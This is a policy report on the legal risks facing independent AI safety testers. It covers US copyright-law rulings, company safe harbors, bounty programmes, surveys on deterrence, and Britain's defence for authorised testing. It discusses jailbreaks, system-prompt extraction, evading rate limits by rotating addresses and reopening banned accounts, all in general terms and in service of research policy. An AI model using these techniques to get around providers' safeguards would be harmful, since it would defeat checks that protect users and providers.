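Jonathan Weiss started the 2024 request by asking for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models solely to research their biases. He proposed no wording for the rule, filed no opening comment and did not speak at the hearing. Other groups made most of the case for it. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group that lobbies for legal protection of security research) and the firm OpenPolicy asked for an exemption that also covered other harmful outputs, such as sexual images and copyright infringement. They eventually settled on the term "AI trustworthiness research". They argued that the existing exemption for security research might not protect someone who makes a model discriminate by race.

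A group of academics, including several who had worked with Longpre on the safe harbor proposal, joined the proceeding in the reply round. They and the Council described three barriers: revocable accounts, query rate limits, and safeguards that block certain inputs or outputs. They said researchers had turned down projects for fear of losing their accounts and facing legal liability. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of the research.

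The opponents were mostly copyright and software interests. Two bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared that the exemption would cover disc players, because manufacturers were adding AI to them. A trade association for app developers thought it could damage "all software markets". The objection that proved most important came from a coalition of creative industries, which argued that the researchers had not identified any access control they needed to break. Its lawyer told the hearing that if fear of breaching a provider's terms was stopping projects, an exemption could not help, because the Office has no power over those terms.

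The Register addressed the complaint that the request was too broad by narrowing it herself. She considered only generative AI systems that people use through a provider's online service, since all the reported difficulties came from such services. She also pointed to Longpre and colleagues' finding that testers favoured Meta's open-weight models. The researchers cited this as evidence that they badly needed protection, but it also suggested that the problem was hosted services, not copyright law.

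She then accepted part of the researchers' case, finding that all four fair use factors would favour them if the research involved any copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. Their request failed because she found against them on causation.

### Accounts, rate limits and safeguards

The Register agreed that a login system is an access control and said that hacking one could violate section 1201. But the researchers had described opening a new account after a ban, borrowing a colleague's account, or using a valid account in ways the provider forbids. Most district courts have held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission to use them, because the login system still works as intended. The U.S. Copyright Office followed those rulings, adding in a footnote that it was not approving the conduct.

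In the Register's view, a rate limit is not an access control, because it requires users to refrain from doing something rather than to supply information. She also did not think that the two methods in the record for dealing with rate limits were circumvention. One was to wait longer between queries, which amounts to obeying the limit and is recommended in OpenAI's own documentation. The other was to send queries from changing network addresses. On that method, she relied on a 2016 case in which a court rejected a section 1201 claim over a website's blocking of certain internet providers, because visitors could still reach the site through others. She also called the record on this point thin, so this finding is weaker than the one about accounts.

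The Register divided the safeguards into filters that check inputs or outputs, hidden instructions that steer the model, and training that makes it less likely to produce harmful text. She found that none of them requires a user to supply anything to gain access, and that an almost endless variety of prompts will get a response. A jailbreak may defeat a safeguard's purpose, but the system appears to process it like any other prompt, so she did not think it disabled or bypassed anything in the sense the statute requires. She also doubted that further training that weakens a model's safeguards would count, partly because research had shown that harmless training can weaken them by accident.

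This reasoning fits a test in which a paying customer gets a chatbot to write something offensive. The customer already has access to the service, so it is hard to say what the safeguard blocked access to, as it is under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Register noticed the same difficulty. She said it was unclear whether users of a hosted service access the model itself, or whether a model is eligible for copyright, but she did not need to settle either question.

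### The evidence of deterrence

The Register accepted the researchers' two best examples as some evidence that providers' account controls hinder research. One jailbreak study left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspension. The image service Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was testing whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures, but he opened new accounts and finished the work. Neither example showed that anyone had held back from research because of section 1201, and Midjourney had not threatened the artist with a claim under it.

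The Register was equally unimpressed by the general statements about chilling effects. Longpre and colleagues had cited security researchers' earlier request for an exemption, OpenAI's accusation that *The New York Times* had hacked ChatGPT, and Weiss's petition itself. She replied that the security researchers had done different research and submitted different evidence, that OpenAI's accusation had no clear link to section 1201, and that asking for an exemption cannot prove the need for one. She also quoted the academics' own statement that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers". She concluded that providers' control of closed services inhibits the research, regardless of section 1201.

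The Register's standard is hard to meet because people rarely document projects they never started. A researcher who drops an idea after consulting a university lawyer leaves no lawsuit as evidence, and may not want to describe the episode in a public filing. The Register partly allowed for this, saying that supporters did not necessarily need to produce threatening letters, but that the lack of any concrete example counted heavily when the legal threat itself looked weak. That seems reasonable for section 1201, but the supporters' failure to meet this standard does not show that researchers are unafraid of the law.

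### Why NTIA supported an exemption

NTIA agreed with the Register about new accounts and rate limits. It disagreed about jailbreaks that get a model to reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. NTIA considered this circumvention because the model's training is supposed to stop it from disclosing those instructions. It therefore thought that section 1201 did restrict some AI research, and it gave weight to academics who said the law deterred them apart from the risk of suspension. It also argued that an exemption would still be useful where a provider's terms ban the research, because the penalty for breaking a contract may be lower than that under section 1201.

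NTIA has the stronger argument about system prompts, or at least the Register did not fully answer it. In the U.S. Copyright Office document, she refers back to her general reasoning on jailbreaks, which works best for newly generated text. A system prompt already exists, and a long one might well be under copyright. But her point about evidence still applies, since no one had identified any research on system prompts that was stopped by section 1201.

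The two agencies also have different jobs. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, said NTIA tends to consider policy, while her office asks what section 1201 authorizes it to do.

### A partial win with a gap

Some supporters of the exemption welcomed the outcome. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs the Hacking Policy Council, called the reasons for the refusal good news because the Office had clarified that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* was more guarded, saying that the ruling lowered researchers' legal risk but did not give them the full protection they had asked for. Both organisations had campaigned for the exemption, so they had reason to present the result favourably.

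The Register's reasoning could help protect researchers who share jailbreaking tools, which an exemption would not have done. An exemption covers only the act of circumvention, and a separate ban applies to distributing circumvention tools. That ban uses the same definition of an access control, so if a court agreed with the Register that a model's safeguards do not control access to a work, a claim over the tool would fail too. The Register also worried that granting an unnecessary exemption would imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

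An exemption is a regulation that researchers can rely on in court if they meet its conditions, whereas the Register's recommendation is an opinion about what the law probably means, and a judge can disagree with it. She also limited most of her findings to the record before her, which contained little about AI built into devices or models that a company runs on its own equipment. Researchers who test ordinary chatbots with their own accounts therefore gained useful reassurance, although no provider seemed to be making the claim it addressed. Two federal bodies disagree about whether researchers who extract system prompts are breaking the law.

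### The older exemption for security research

The Librarian of Congress granted security researchers narrow exemptions in 2006, for music CDs whose copy protection created security holes, and in 2010, for certain video games. A broader exemption followed in 2015.

| Round | Change to the security research exemption |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Covered consumer devices, land vehicles and some medical devices. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, work in a controlled environment and break no other law. Most of it took effect a year late. |
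| 2018 | Dropped the list of devices and the controlled environment. Allowed research on other people's systems with the permission of the owner or operator. |
| 2021 | Dropped the condition that the research break no other law, while warning that other laws still apply. |
| 2024 | Renewed without expansion. |

The 2021 change was important because, until then, a researcher who broke some other law could also lose the copyright exemption. Security researchers also had an easier time proving causation because their complaint concerned software inside particular devices, often ones they had bought, and they could not examine it without breaking a digital lock. In 2018, the Justice Department's computer-crime section also supported loosening the exemption's conditions.

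The exemption has never let researchers test someone else's computer without the owner's permission, which is what most independent testing of hosted models involves. NTIA wanted to drop this limit for AI research. The Register called that a "dramatic expansion" and said she would have to consider the risk of abuse and the cost to providers, who pay for the computing behind every query. NTIA had also suggested reading the existing exemption to cover some AI research, on the theory that biased output is a security flaw. The Register declined because no one had petitioned for that expansion and because the permission requirement would still exclude the researchers asking for help.

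### The 2027 cycle

The next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) summarises a notice of 28 October 2026, in which the Register said she intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. The security research exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. Renewal is much easier than winning a new exemption. Weinberg's *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)* describes his request to renew an exemption for 3D printers, which succeeded because no one opposed it.

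The notice groups the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. The only subject the Office's summary mentions is repair, so it is unclear whether any class covers AI research. If none does, AI researchers will have to wait for the following round, because the deadline for new petitions was 24 August 2026.

Supporters of the ten classes must file their first comments by 7 December 2026. Opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), which opened the round, tells supporters to present their complete case in the first comments and bars new evidence from the replies. In 2024 the academics filed only a reply, and the Hacking Policy Council left much of its detail about access controls to its reply. Doing either in this round would risk having evidence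 excluded.

Petitioners who are refused an exemption may still win part of it later. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, campaigners for the right to repair commercial equipment failed in 2021 and returned in 2024 with four detailed examples. The Register still rejected their broad request but recommended an exemption for one of the four, commercial food preparation equipment in shops and restaurants. For AI researchers, equivalent evidence would be a named project that someone abandoned because of section 1201, or a provider's letter threatening a claim under it.

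Companies have also begun to use section 1201 against automated access to their services. Techdirt's *dmca 1201*, a collection of its reporting on the law, covers suits by Google and Reddit against SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's suit but allowed the company to refile. In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Stoltz (2026) warns that such laws burden researchers and journalists who analyse the open web. The cases do not involve AI testers, but a researcher who sends a model a million queries also relies on automated access that the provider may not want. In 2024 the Register said there was no sign of providers using section 1201 to deter AI research. If a court accepts one of these claims, researchers will have a more concrete reason to fear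 the law than they had then.

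## What policy audits, surveys and reported cases show about deterrence

The Copyright Office considered only section 1201, but AI researchers complain more about losing their accounts. Company policies, surveys and reported incidents give good reason to believe that risks beyond section 1201 deter some testers, though nobody has measured how much testing goes undone.

### Seven companies' policies in early 2024

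To support their case for a safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues reviewed the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They recorded what access each company gave researchers, whether it paid for reports of faults, what legal protection it promised and how it dealt with users who broke its rules.

| What they looked for | Which companies had it |
|---|---|
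| A legal safe harbor for research on model faults beyond security | None in full. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had partial ones, and Cohere allowed adversarial testing without a legal promise |
| Details of how the company enforces its usage policy | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| A specific reason when the company blocks a prompt | None. Google and Inflection gave a general justification |
| A way to appeal | OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney |

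The partial safe harbors were narrow. Anthropic and Meta protected research on conventional security flaws, and each kept the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI's safe harbor was the broadest, and the company had extended it to some research on models after reading a draft of the paper.

An audit like this shows what a careful tester, or her university's lawyer, would have concluded from reading the rules, but not how often companies enforced them. Longpre and colleagues describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. They also emailed OpenAI to ask whether its usage policy exempted research, and received no reply. They were campaigning for the protections they found missing, but the policies were public and they explained their scoring, so anyone could check it. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), published seven months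 later, likewise found that few developers had adequate appeals processes and warned that existing safe harbors might not prevent a chilling effect.

### What has changed at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies now pay some outsiders to find jailbreaks, but neither gives the public general permission to look for them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass a model's safeguards through jailbreaking or prompt injection "without prior authorization from Anthropic". It also bars anyone who has lost an account from opening another. Approved users can apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, which helps people whose ordinary work triggers the filters.

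In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic promises not to sue. The policy excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of models, and Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks in the same document, even though its usage policy forbids outsiders to look for them without permission.

Anthropic now has an appeals process, which Longpre and colleagues had not found in 2024. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months it had banned 1.45 million accounts. The figures do not separate researchers from other users. With bans on this scale, most decisions are presumably automated.

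OpenAI has expanded its rewards for outside testers. In March 2026 it opened a public programme that pays for reports of safety faults, such as hidden text that makes a user's AI agent leak private information (OpenAI, 2026). The programme excludes jailbreaks, but the company runs private campaigns on particular dangers. In July, it made its campaign on biological risks permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, the company vets applicants, and a non-disclosure agreement covers everything they find. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* has a similar agreement, and participants need permission to disclose even faults that the company has fixed.

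These programmes are an improvement for the people they admit, and they suggest that the companies value the research. But participants give up much of their independence, because the company chooses the target and can keep the results private. Someone who wants to publish an unwelcome finding about a chatbot is in much the same position as in 2024.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have "historically created friction for good-faith work" by people who use the company's models to defend computer systems. A filter that cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker probably cannot distinguish a tester from an attacker either.

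### Surveys and interviews with security researchers

No survey appears to isolate AI safety research. The closest quantitative evidence is *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, a 2017 study of people who look for flaws in software and devices. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues invited 1,369 people who had taken part in mailing lists about software vulnerabilities and received 110 usable responses (8%).

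In the survey, 49.1% of respondents said they had at some point feared legal action as a consequence of vulnerability research. Of those, 52.7% said the fear had led them to drop or modify a project, or about a quarter of the whole sample. About 22% had received a legal threat, and two people had been defendants in court. One respondent "sat on a vuln for a decade", and another destroyed their notes and did something else.

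The invitation mentioned only "challenges" facing researchers, so it should not have especially attracted people with legal grievances. The survey also asked about four other reasons for avoiding a target, such as a lack of computing power. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly that legal concerns had put them off as to agree strongly with the other reasons. But a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that concern about it had made them avoid a target, so the exact percentages deserve some scepticism. The low response rate is another reason for caution, and the mailing lists would have missed anyone who had already left the field.

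Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also had two academics and two independent researchers ask 75 makers of consumer technology for permission to test one of their products. After exclusions, 13 of the 33 companies that heard from an academic agreed, compared with 2 of the 20 that heard from an independent researcher. Part of this gap may be because fewer companies in the second group had a published policy on vulnerability reports. The team had trouble recruiting researchers to send the requests. Three people agreed and then withdrew, two because they feared retaliation from companies they dealt with.

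A newer survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), suggests that legal threats are common but often fail. Its respondents were 90 security researchers and 22 journalists. Doe and Whittaker advertised the survey openly online, so it has no response rate, and they warned that people who had received threats might be more inclined to answer. Of the researchers, 52% had received a legal threat. Of all respondents who had received one, 63% did not retract or change their work. Yet 44% of the full sample said that fear of threats, including those from criminals as well as lawyers, had affected their research or reporting.

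The last two figures are compatible. People have a reason to defend a project they have finished, but when choosing the next one they can avoid the trouble by picking a different target. Studies that cover only responses to threats will therefore miss some of the deterrence. In some cases, an employer also made the decision to retract because it did not want to risk a lawsuit.

Interviews give a better idea of how deterrence works. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States about 130 projects and incidents. They also interviewed eight professionals who help researchers in legal difficulty. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the findings, reports that participants had abandoned projects, withheld results and avoided whole subjects.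 Some kept vulnerabilities secret because they were afraid to report them. Three participants had been offered "life-changing money" for such secrets, according to *Above the Parapets*, an account of the study by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers.

Participants mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This is probably the study's most relevant finding for AI, because almost every test of a hosted model is subject to a provider's terms. Participants also said that a legal threat could be disruptive and expensive even when it had a weak basis and nobody acted on it. But the interviewers sought out people with experience of legal risk, so the study cannot show how common such experience is among researchers.

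Two other studies had similar findings. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, interviewed twenty security researchers, who named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as sources of risk, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*. In an NTIA survey cited by Lawfare, 60% of researchers gave the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor to disclose a flaw. The NTIA result is about whether researchers report flaws, not whether they look for them.

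It is hard to say whether AI testers are more or less fearful than these security researchers, who have a longer history of lawsuits and prosecutions to worry about. But many security researchers can buy a device and test it at home, while a tester of a hosted model can lose access overnight. None of these surveys covered that risk.

### Bans, threats and lawsuits over AI testing

The best-documented ban is that of Reid Southen, the artist whose tests of Midjourney the Copyright Office considered. According to VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal ‘safe harbor’*, he said that Midjourney had banned him three times, which cost him nearly $300. The first ban came within eight hours of his investigation and posting of the results. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, say that he received no warning or justification, and that blocks on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to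 open new accounts. The timing suggests that Midjourney reacted to his testing or his posts, though it does not show which.

Longpre and colleagues also knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection over public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot count the cases, check what the researchers had done or find out whether they got their accounts back.

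Legal threats over AI testing are harder to find. Midjourney's terms once warned that the company would "come find You" if you knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money. Longpre and colleagues saw this as an attempt to deter research into copied images, but the warning was about infringement and addressed every user.

The most prominent accusation is OpenAI's claim that *The New York Times* had "hacked" ChatGPT. OpenAI made the claim while defending itself against the newspaper's lawsuit, and it did not sue over the prompts. The *Times* was using the prompts to gather evidence for that lawsuit and could afford lawyers, so this was not a legal attack on a safety researcher.

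| Event | Reported examples in AI testing | Independent safety testers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension or ban | Midjourney's bans of Southen; undisclosed cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection | One named person, if copyright testing counts as safety testing, and an unknown number of others |
| Legal threat or accusation | Midjourney's general warning; OpenAI's accusation against *The New York Times* | No named person |
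| Lawsuit by a developer | None known | None known |
| Court judgment | None known | None known |

Conventional security research has produced many more legal threats. Disclose.io's archive, *Research Threats*, listed 75 incidents as of July 2026. The latest was in May, when Microsoft drew criticism for threatening a possible criminal investigation of a researcher who had published unpatched Windows flaws. The archive relies on incidents becoming public, so it may miss private letters that persuade people to drop projects. Private threats over AI testing may also go unrecorded, so the table gives a minimum count of threats. Its count of lawsuits should be more reliable because lawsuits are usually public.

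### What published jailbreak research can prove

Sceptics of a large chilling effect can point to the amount of published adversarial research. Longpre and colleagues cite about twenty studies of ways around AI safeguards, most of them from 2023. Researchers published these under their own names, and at least two tested GPT-4, a hosted model whose terms prohibited such work. If the terms deterred researchers as strongly as their wording suggests, there should have been far fewer of these studies.

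Testers can also turn to open-weight models. And when OpenAI and Anthropic offer money for jailbreaks, testers can lawfully do work that the companies' terms otherwise forbid.

These are good reasons to doubt that legal risk has stopped most adversarial research. They are weaker evidence about particular projects, because a list of published papers leaves out abandoned projects. The number of papers could also grow every year while researchers avoid the tests that providers would most dislike. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to study milder attacks, and to work on text instead of images, because more provocative tests might have consequences.

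Longpre and colleagues also say that uncertainty about disclosure leads some people to share findings only with close contacts, and that many researchers wait to see what happens to others before they begin. If so, a single well-publicised ban could deter many of them, though a long period without lawsuits could gradually reassure them.

Open-weight models are only a partial substitute for hosted products in testing. A hosted product may include input and output filters and an interface that blocks some requests. Testing a downloaded model does not test these protections, and a fault found in the model might be blocked in the hosted product. Even with access to the hosted product, a tester may be unable to tell whether the model or a filter refused a request. The complete product still needs testing because it is what the public uses.

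The popularity of open-weight models is also ambiguous evidence that researchers fear bans. Researchers also like these models because they can examine the internal workings and keep using the same version, and hosted models rarely allow either. Many would probably choose open-weight models for these reasons even if every provider promised not to ban researchers.

The sceptics therefore have the better argument about lawsuits, since no developer is known to have sued an independent safety tester and much research has gone ahead. Their argument is weaker on account bans, which do happen and can interrupt a researcher's other work. The evidence is more consistent with a moderate effect on which products people test and what they publish than with a general collapse of testing, but it does not quantify that effect.

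### How a study could measure the effect

The most practical study would look at research on a provider's models before and after it adopts a safe harbor. A simple comparison would be misleading, because research on AI grows for many other reasons. The study would also need similar providers that did not adopt one, so that it could subtract the general trend:

Estimated effect = (change at providers that adopted) − (change at providers that did not)

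Suppose that testers published 40 adversarial studies of one provider's hosted models in the year before it adopted a safe harbor and 70 in the year after. Over the same period, studies of a comparable provider without a safe harbor rose from 40 to 60. The increases were 30 and 20, so the safe harbor led to an estimated 10 additional studies. This assumes that both providers would have seen the same increase without it.

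The adoption dates should be fairly easy to obtain, because HackerOne's dated records of organisations' policies include an entry for its AI research safe harbor. For example, a May 2026 record for a programme that Anthropic had closed to new reports lists the general safe harbor as adopted and has a blank entry for the AI one. OpenAI's extension of its protection in early 2024 could serve as an earlier test, but a small effect would be hard to interpret because it is unclear what the protection covered.

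Researchers would have to guard against three errors. A provider might adopt a safe harbor in the same month that it releases a popular model or starts paying for jailbreaks, and either could attract testers on its own. With so few large providers, one unusual company could determine the result. Testers might also move from one provider to another. If five studies moved to the provider with the safe harbor, its total would rise by five, the other's would fall by five, and the formula would give an effect of ten even though no additional research had taken place. Researchers should therefore also report the combined total.

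The number of published papers is an incomplete measure of testing. Private bounty programmes may increase testing while reducing publication, because participants sign non-disclosure agreements. A good study would also ask providers how many outside reports they received, and would sort published work by subject to see whether testers had become more willing to try sensitive tests. It would need to run long enough to allow for the delay between a test and its publication.

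A provider could get stronger evidence by running an experiment. It could accept a group of qualified researchers, give a randomly chosen half written protection from suspension immediately, and give the rest the same protection six months later. Any large difference in what the two groups tested during those six months would probably come from the protection. But the result would hold only for people willing to identify themselves to the provider, and the most worried testers might never apply.

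Someone independent of the providers would have to record research plans before researchers abandoned them. A university or funder could ask researchers to register their ideas in confidence, then ask a year later which had gone ahead and why the others had not. People abandon projects for many reasons, and some would misremember or omit the real one, but these records would still provide the named, dated examples that the Copyright Office wanted and did not receive.

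## What company promises and statutory defences for testers cover

No existing protection covers every risk an independent AI tester faces. Company promises and statutory defences differ on five points: which tests they cover, who qualifies, whose claims they bar, whether testers keep their accounts, and who decides whether they acted in good faith. Strict terms on one point can undo most of the benefit of generous terms on another. For example, a company that promises never to sue good-faith researchers gives up very little if it alone decides who acted in good faith.

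### The two halves of the 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues wanted their legal safe harbor to cover research on all kinds of harmful model behaviour, and to protect anyone who followed its rules, with no application required. They also thought companies could deter honest researchers by reserving the sole right to judge whether someone had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had done.

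The technical safe harbor is harder to design. A company decides whether to sue weeks or months after a test, when its lawyers can read the tester's report. It may suspend an account within minutes, often automatically, when it has only a series of alarming prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for testers in advance, so that the company would not have to guess their intent from the prompts. They also wanted companies to explain suspensions and give researchers a proper way to appeal.

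Three of the same researchers then made the argument to US policymakers in a memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). It pointed out that Congress encourages companies to reward and protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. In February 2025, Stanford HAI complained that company policies still did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to national security.

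### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor of January 2026 is the closest thing to a ready-made version of the proposal. According to HackerOne, organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms of service. In its customer guide, HackerOne describes this research as probing a model's behaviour, looking for unintended outputs, getting past safety measures and testing robustness. This scope is much wider than computer security and would include most jailbreak research.

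HackerOne had earlier asked the Justice Department to explain how its charging policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that without further guidance the industry had to do the groundwork itself.

HackerOne's position on good faith is better for testers than sole discretion, because its guide says an organisation should not decide alone whether a tester acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should try to reach agreement and, failing that, look to best practices and standards. The organisation also cannot withdraw protection retroactively from research that met the conditions. But nobody has the authority to settle a dispute. That is tolerable in security research, where people have argued about good practice for decades, but AI testers have far less established practice to appeal to. For example, there is no accepted limit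 on how many harmful outputs a person may generate to show that a fault is common.

HackerOne does not mention account suspensions in either description. An exemption from the terms of service may imply that the company will not close a tester's account for exempted conduct, but an automated filter could still close it, and the tester would then need a person to read her appeal. She also has to check whether the company's programme lists the model she wants to test, because adopting the safe harbor does not change which systems the programme covers.

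Adoption of HackerOne's AI safe harbor is likely to be slow. New programmes get the company's older safe harbor, which covers conventional security research, by default, but customers have to select the AI version. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) put adoption of the older version at 29% in May 2026, more than three years after its launch. Most of the rest used their own legal wording, which pwnkit considered weaker. The audit is an informal count of HackerOne's public directory, published with the documentation for an automated testing tool. Still, the AI version will probably not spread faster, because it is opt-in and covers a newer kind of research.

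No leading AI developer appears to have announced adopting the AI version of HackerOne's safe harbor. HackerOne named Anthropic in its launch announcement, but only in a list of customers.

HackerOne also has a commercial interest in more testing and in terms that its customers will accept. It sells bug bounty programmes and AI red-teaming, and it offers the safe harbor to those customers, who are the companies that testers need protection from. This is no reason to think the text is bad, but Cohen's description of it as "removing uncertainty on both sides" goes too far, since the text removes only the adopter's own legal claims.

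### What developers promise in their own policies

Most testers of the best-known models have to rely on the developer's own disclosure policy. Companies originally wrote such policies for people who find security flaws in websites and networks. The conventional terms in Anthropic's policy, for example, would suit AI research badly even if the company dropped its exclusion of model testing.

CyberScoop quotes Anthropic's requirement that researchers take only the actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. This is sensible for a website, where one successful intrusion is proof. But a model may refuse a request ninety-nine times and comply once, so proving a fault often means measuring how frequently it occurs, which takes hundreds of attempts. A careful statistical study could therefore appear to break the rule.

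Researchers must also notify the company before telling anyone else about a flaw. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. The usual reason for delay is to give the company time to repair the flaw before criminals can use it. That reason applies to some jailbreaks, but much less to a finding that a model gives worse advice to one group of people, because people can protect themselves only if they know about it.

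In 2024, OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its promise. These terms cover the right subject, but Longpre and colleagues found their limits unclear. A journalist, or an artist such as Reid Southen, could not be sure of protection, because "academic" might refer to the researcher rather than the research. Cohere permitted adversarial attacks but required testers to disclose what they found. This permission is useful even without a legal promise, because a company that has invited people to attack its product would have difficulty claiming that they lacked authorisation.

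Companies that promise not to sue researchers have a reason to keep some discretion, because a fraudster can claim to be a researcher and the company needs some way to reject the claim. American courts also often require a party with discretion under a contract to use it honestly. But a tester would learn whether that rule protected her only in a lawsuit, which the promise was meant to spare her.

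### Access programmes and the choice of critics

Developers also let selected outsiders do work that their terms otherwise forbid. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has a red-teaming network, private bounties and a programme through which researchers can apply for access to study subjects such as safety and misuse.

Account protection is easiest to provide this way, because the company knows who the tester is, can exempt her account from its filters, and can give her a version of the model that the public does not get. For dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, it is hard to see how else a company could responsibly allow the work.

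A company that chooses its own testers can skew the selection without rejecting anyone for being hostile. It can favour people who have been easy to work with, or projects on faults it already plans to fix, and applicants who get no reply will never know why. Even if the company chose fairly, outsiders could not easily tell. Testers who hope to be invited back also have a reason to be tactful.

Letting universities or nonprofits vouch for testers would reduce this problem but not end it. A university has less to lose from an embarrassing finding than a developer does, though some universities receive money or computing power from the same developers. Universities would also tend to vouch for their own staff, which could exclude people like Southen, who produced some of the best-known evidence about copied images without a university behind him. An access programme can therefore supplement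 a general safe harbor, particularly for dangerous tests, but is a poor replacement for one.

### The British defence for authorised testers

Sections 111 and 112 of Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* address tests that may produce illegal images, where a company's permission does not help the tester. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and both sections have been in force since 29 June, but neither protects testers yet.

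Testers cannot use the defence until three steps are complete. The Secretary of State (a senior minister) must first draft regulations that create it. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve them. Finally, the minister must authorise particular people or organisations to test. In late November 2026, UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packages before Parliament* had a single entry, for regulations about who may report intimate images. There therefore appear to be no testing regulations or authorised testers, and anyone who runs such a test appears to face the same legal risk as before the Act.

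The government's original clause dealt only with tools for making child abuse images. In *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower*, the Home Office minister, Hanson, explained that its replacement would also cover advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The defence can apply to investigating whether someone made or adapted a piece of technology to produce prohibited material, as when an expert examines a model that offenders have been trading. It can also apply to testing whether an ordinary product could produce such material. Activities "in connection with" a test also count, which probably includes storing the results securely. It is less clear whether a developer could use the images to train a better filter.

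Section 112 lists the offences to which the defence can apply, with separate lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The offences for England and Wales include making or possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, creating fake intimate images of adults and possessing a manual on child abuse. They also include a new offence of making or possessing a tool for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the defence would let organisations possess such tools to find out what the tools can do.

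The list omits the same Act's offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating fake intimate images. A tester who modifies a model to see how easily it becomes such a tool would have to rely on that offence's own defences, one of which covers acts done to prevent crime. The list also contains no computer misuse, terrorism or weapons offences. The minister can add offences with Parliament's approval.

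Ministers will also decide most of what matters to a tester. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, let the minister vary, suspend or withdraw it, impose fees to recover the government's costs, and make a breach of conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations, because the UK government regards them as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and says the list of testers may need to change quickly. An important detail in the regulations will be whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. If so, a lapse in record-keeping could expose her to prosecution for a serious sexual offence, rather than to a fine at most.

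The UK government expects to authorise AI developers and child protection charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online and has them removed. It also promised to set up a group of experts to design safeguards against leaks and protect testers' wellbeing, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025). The Act refers only to "persons", so a university or an individual could qualify too, although fees and security conditions may deter them.

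The Internet Watch Foundation, a likely tester, supports the change, according to its *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025) reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the defence but wanted testing to be compulsory.

Her objection points to a real limit, because the defence will permit tests but won't require anyone to carry them out or cooperate with them. An authorised charity could test an open-weight model on its own computers. If it tested a hosted model without the provider's agreement, it would be safe from prosecution for the listed offences, but the provider could still close the charity's account.

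### Hacking defences in Belgium and Portugal

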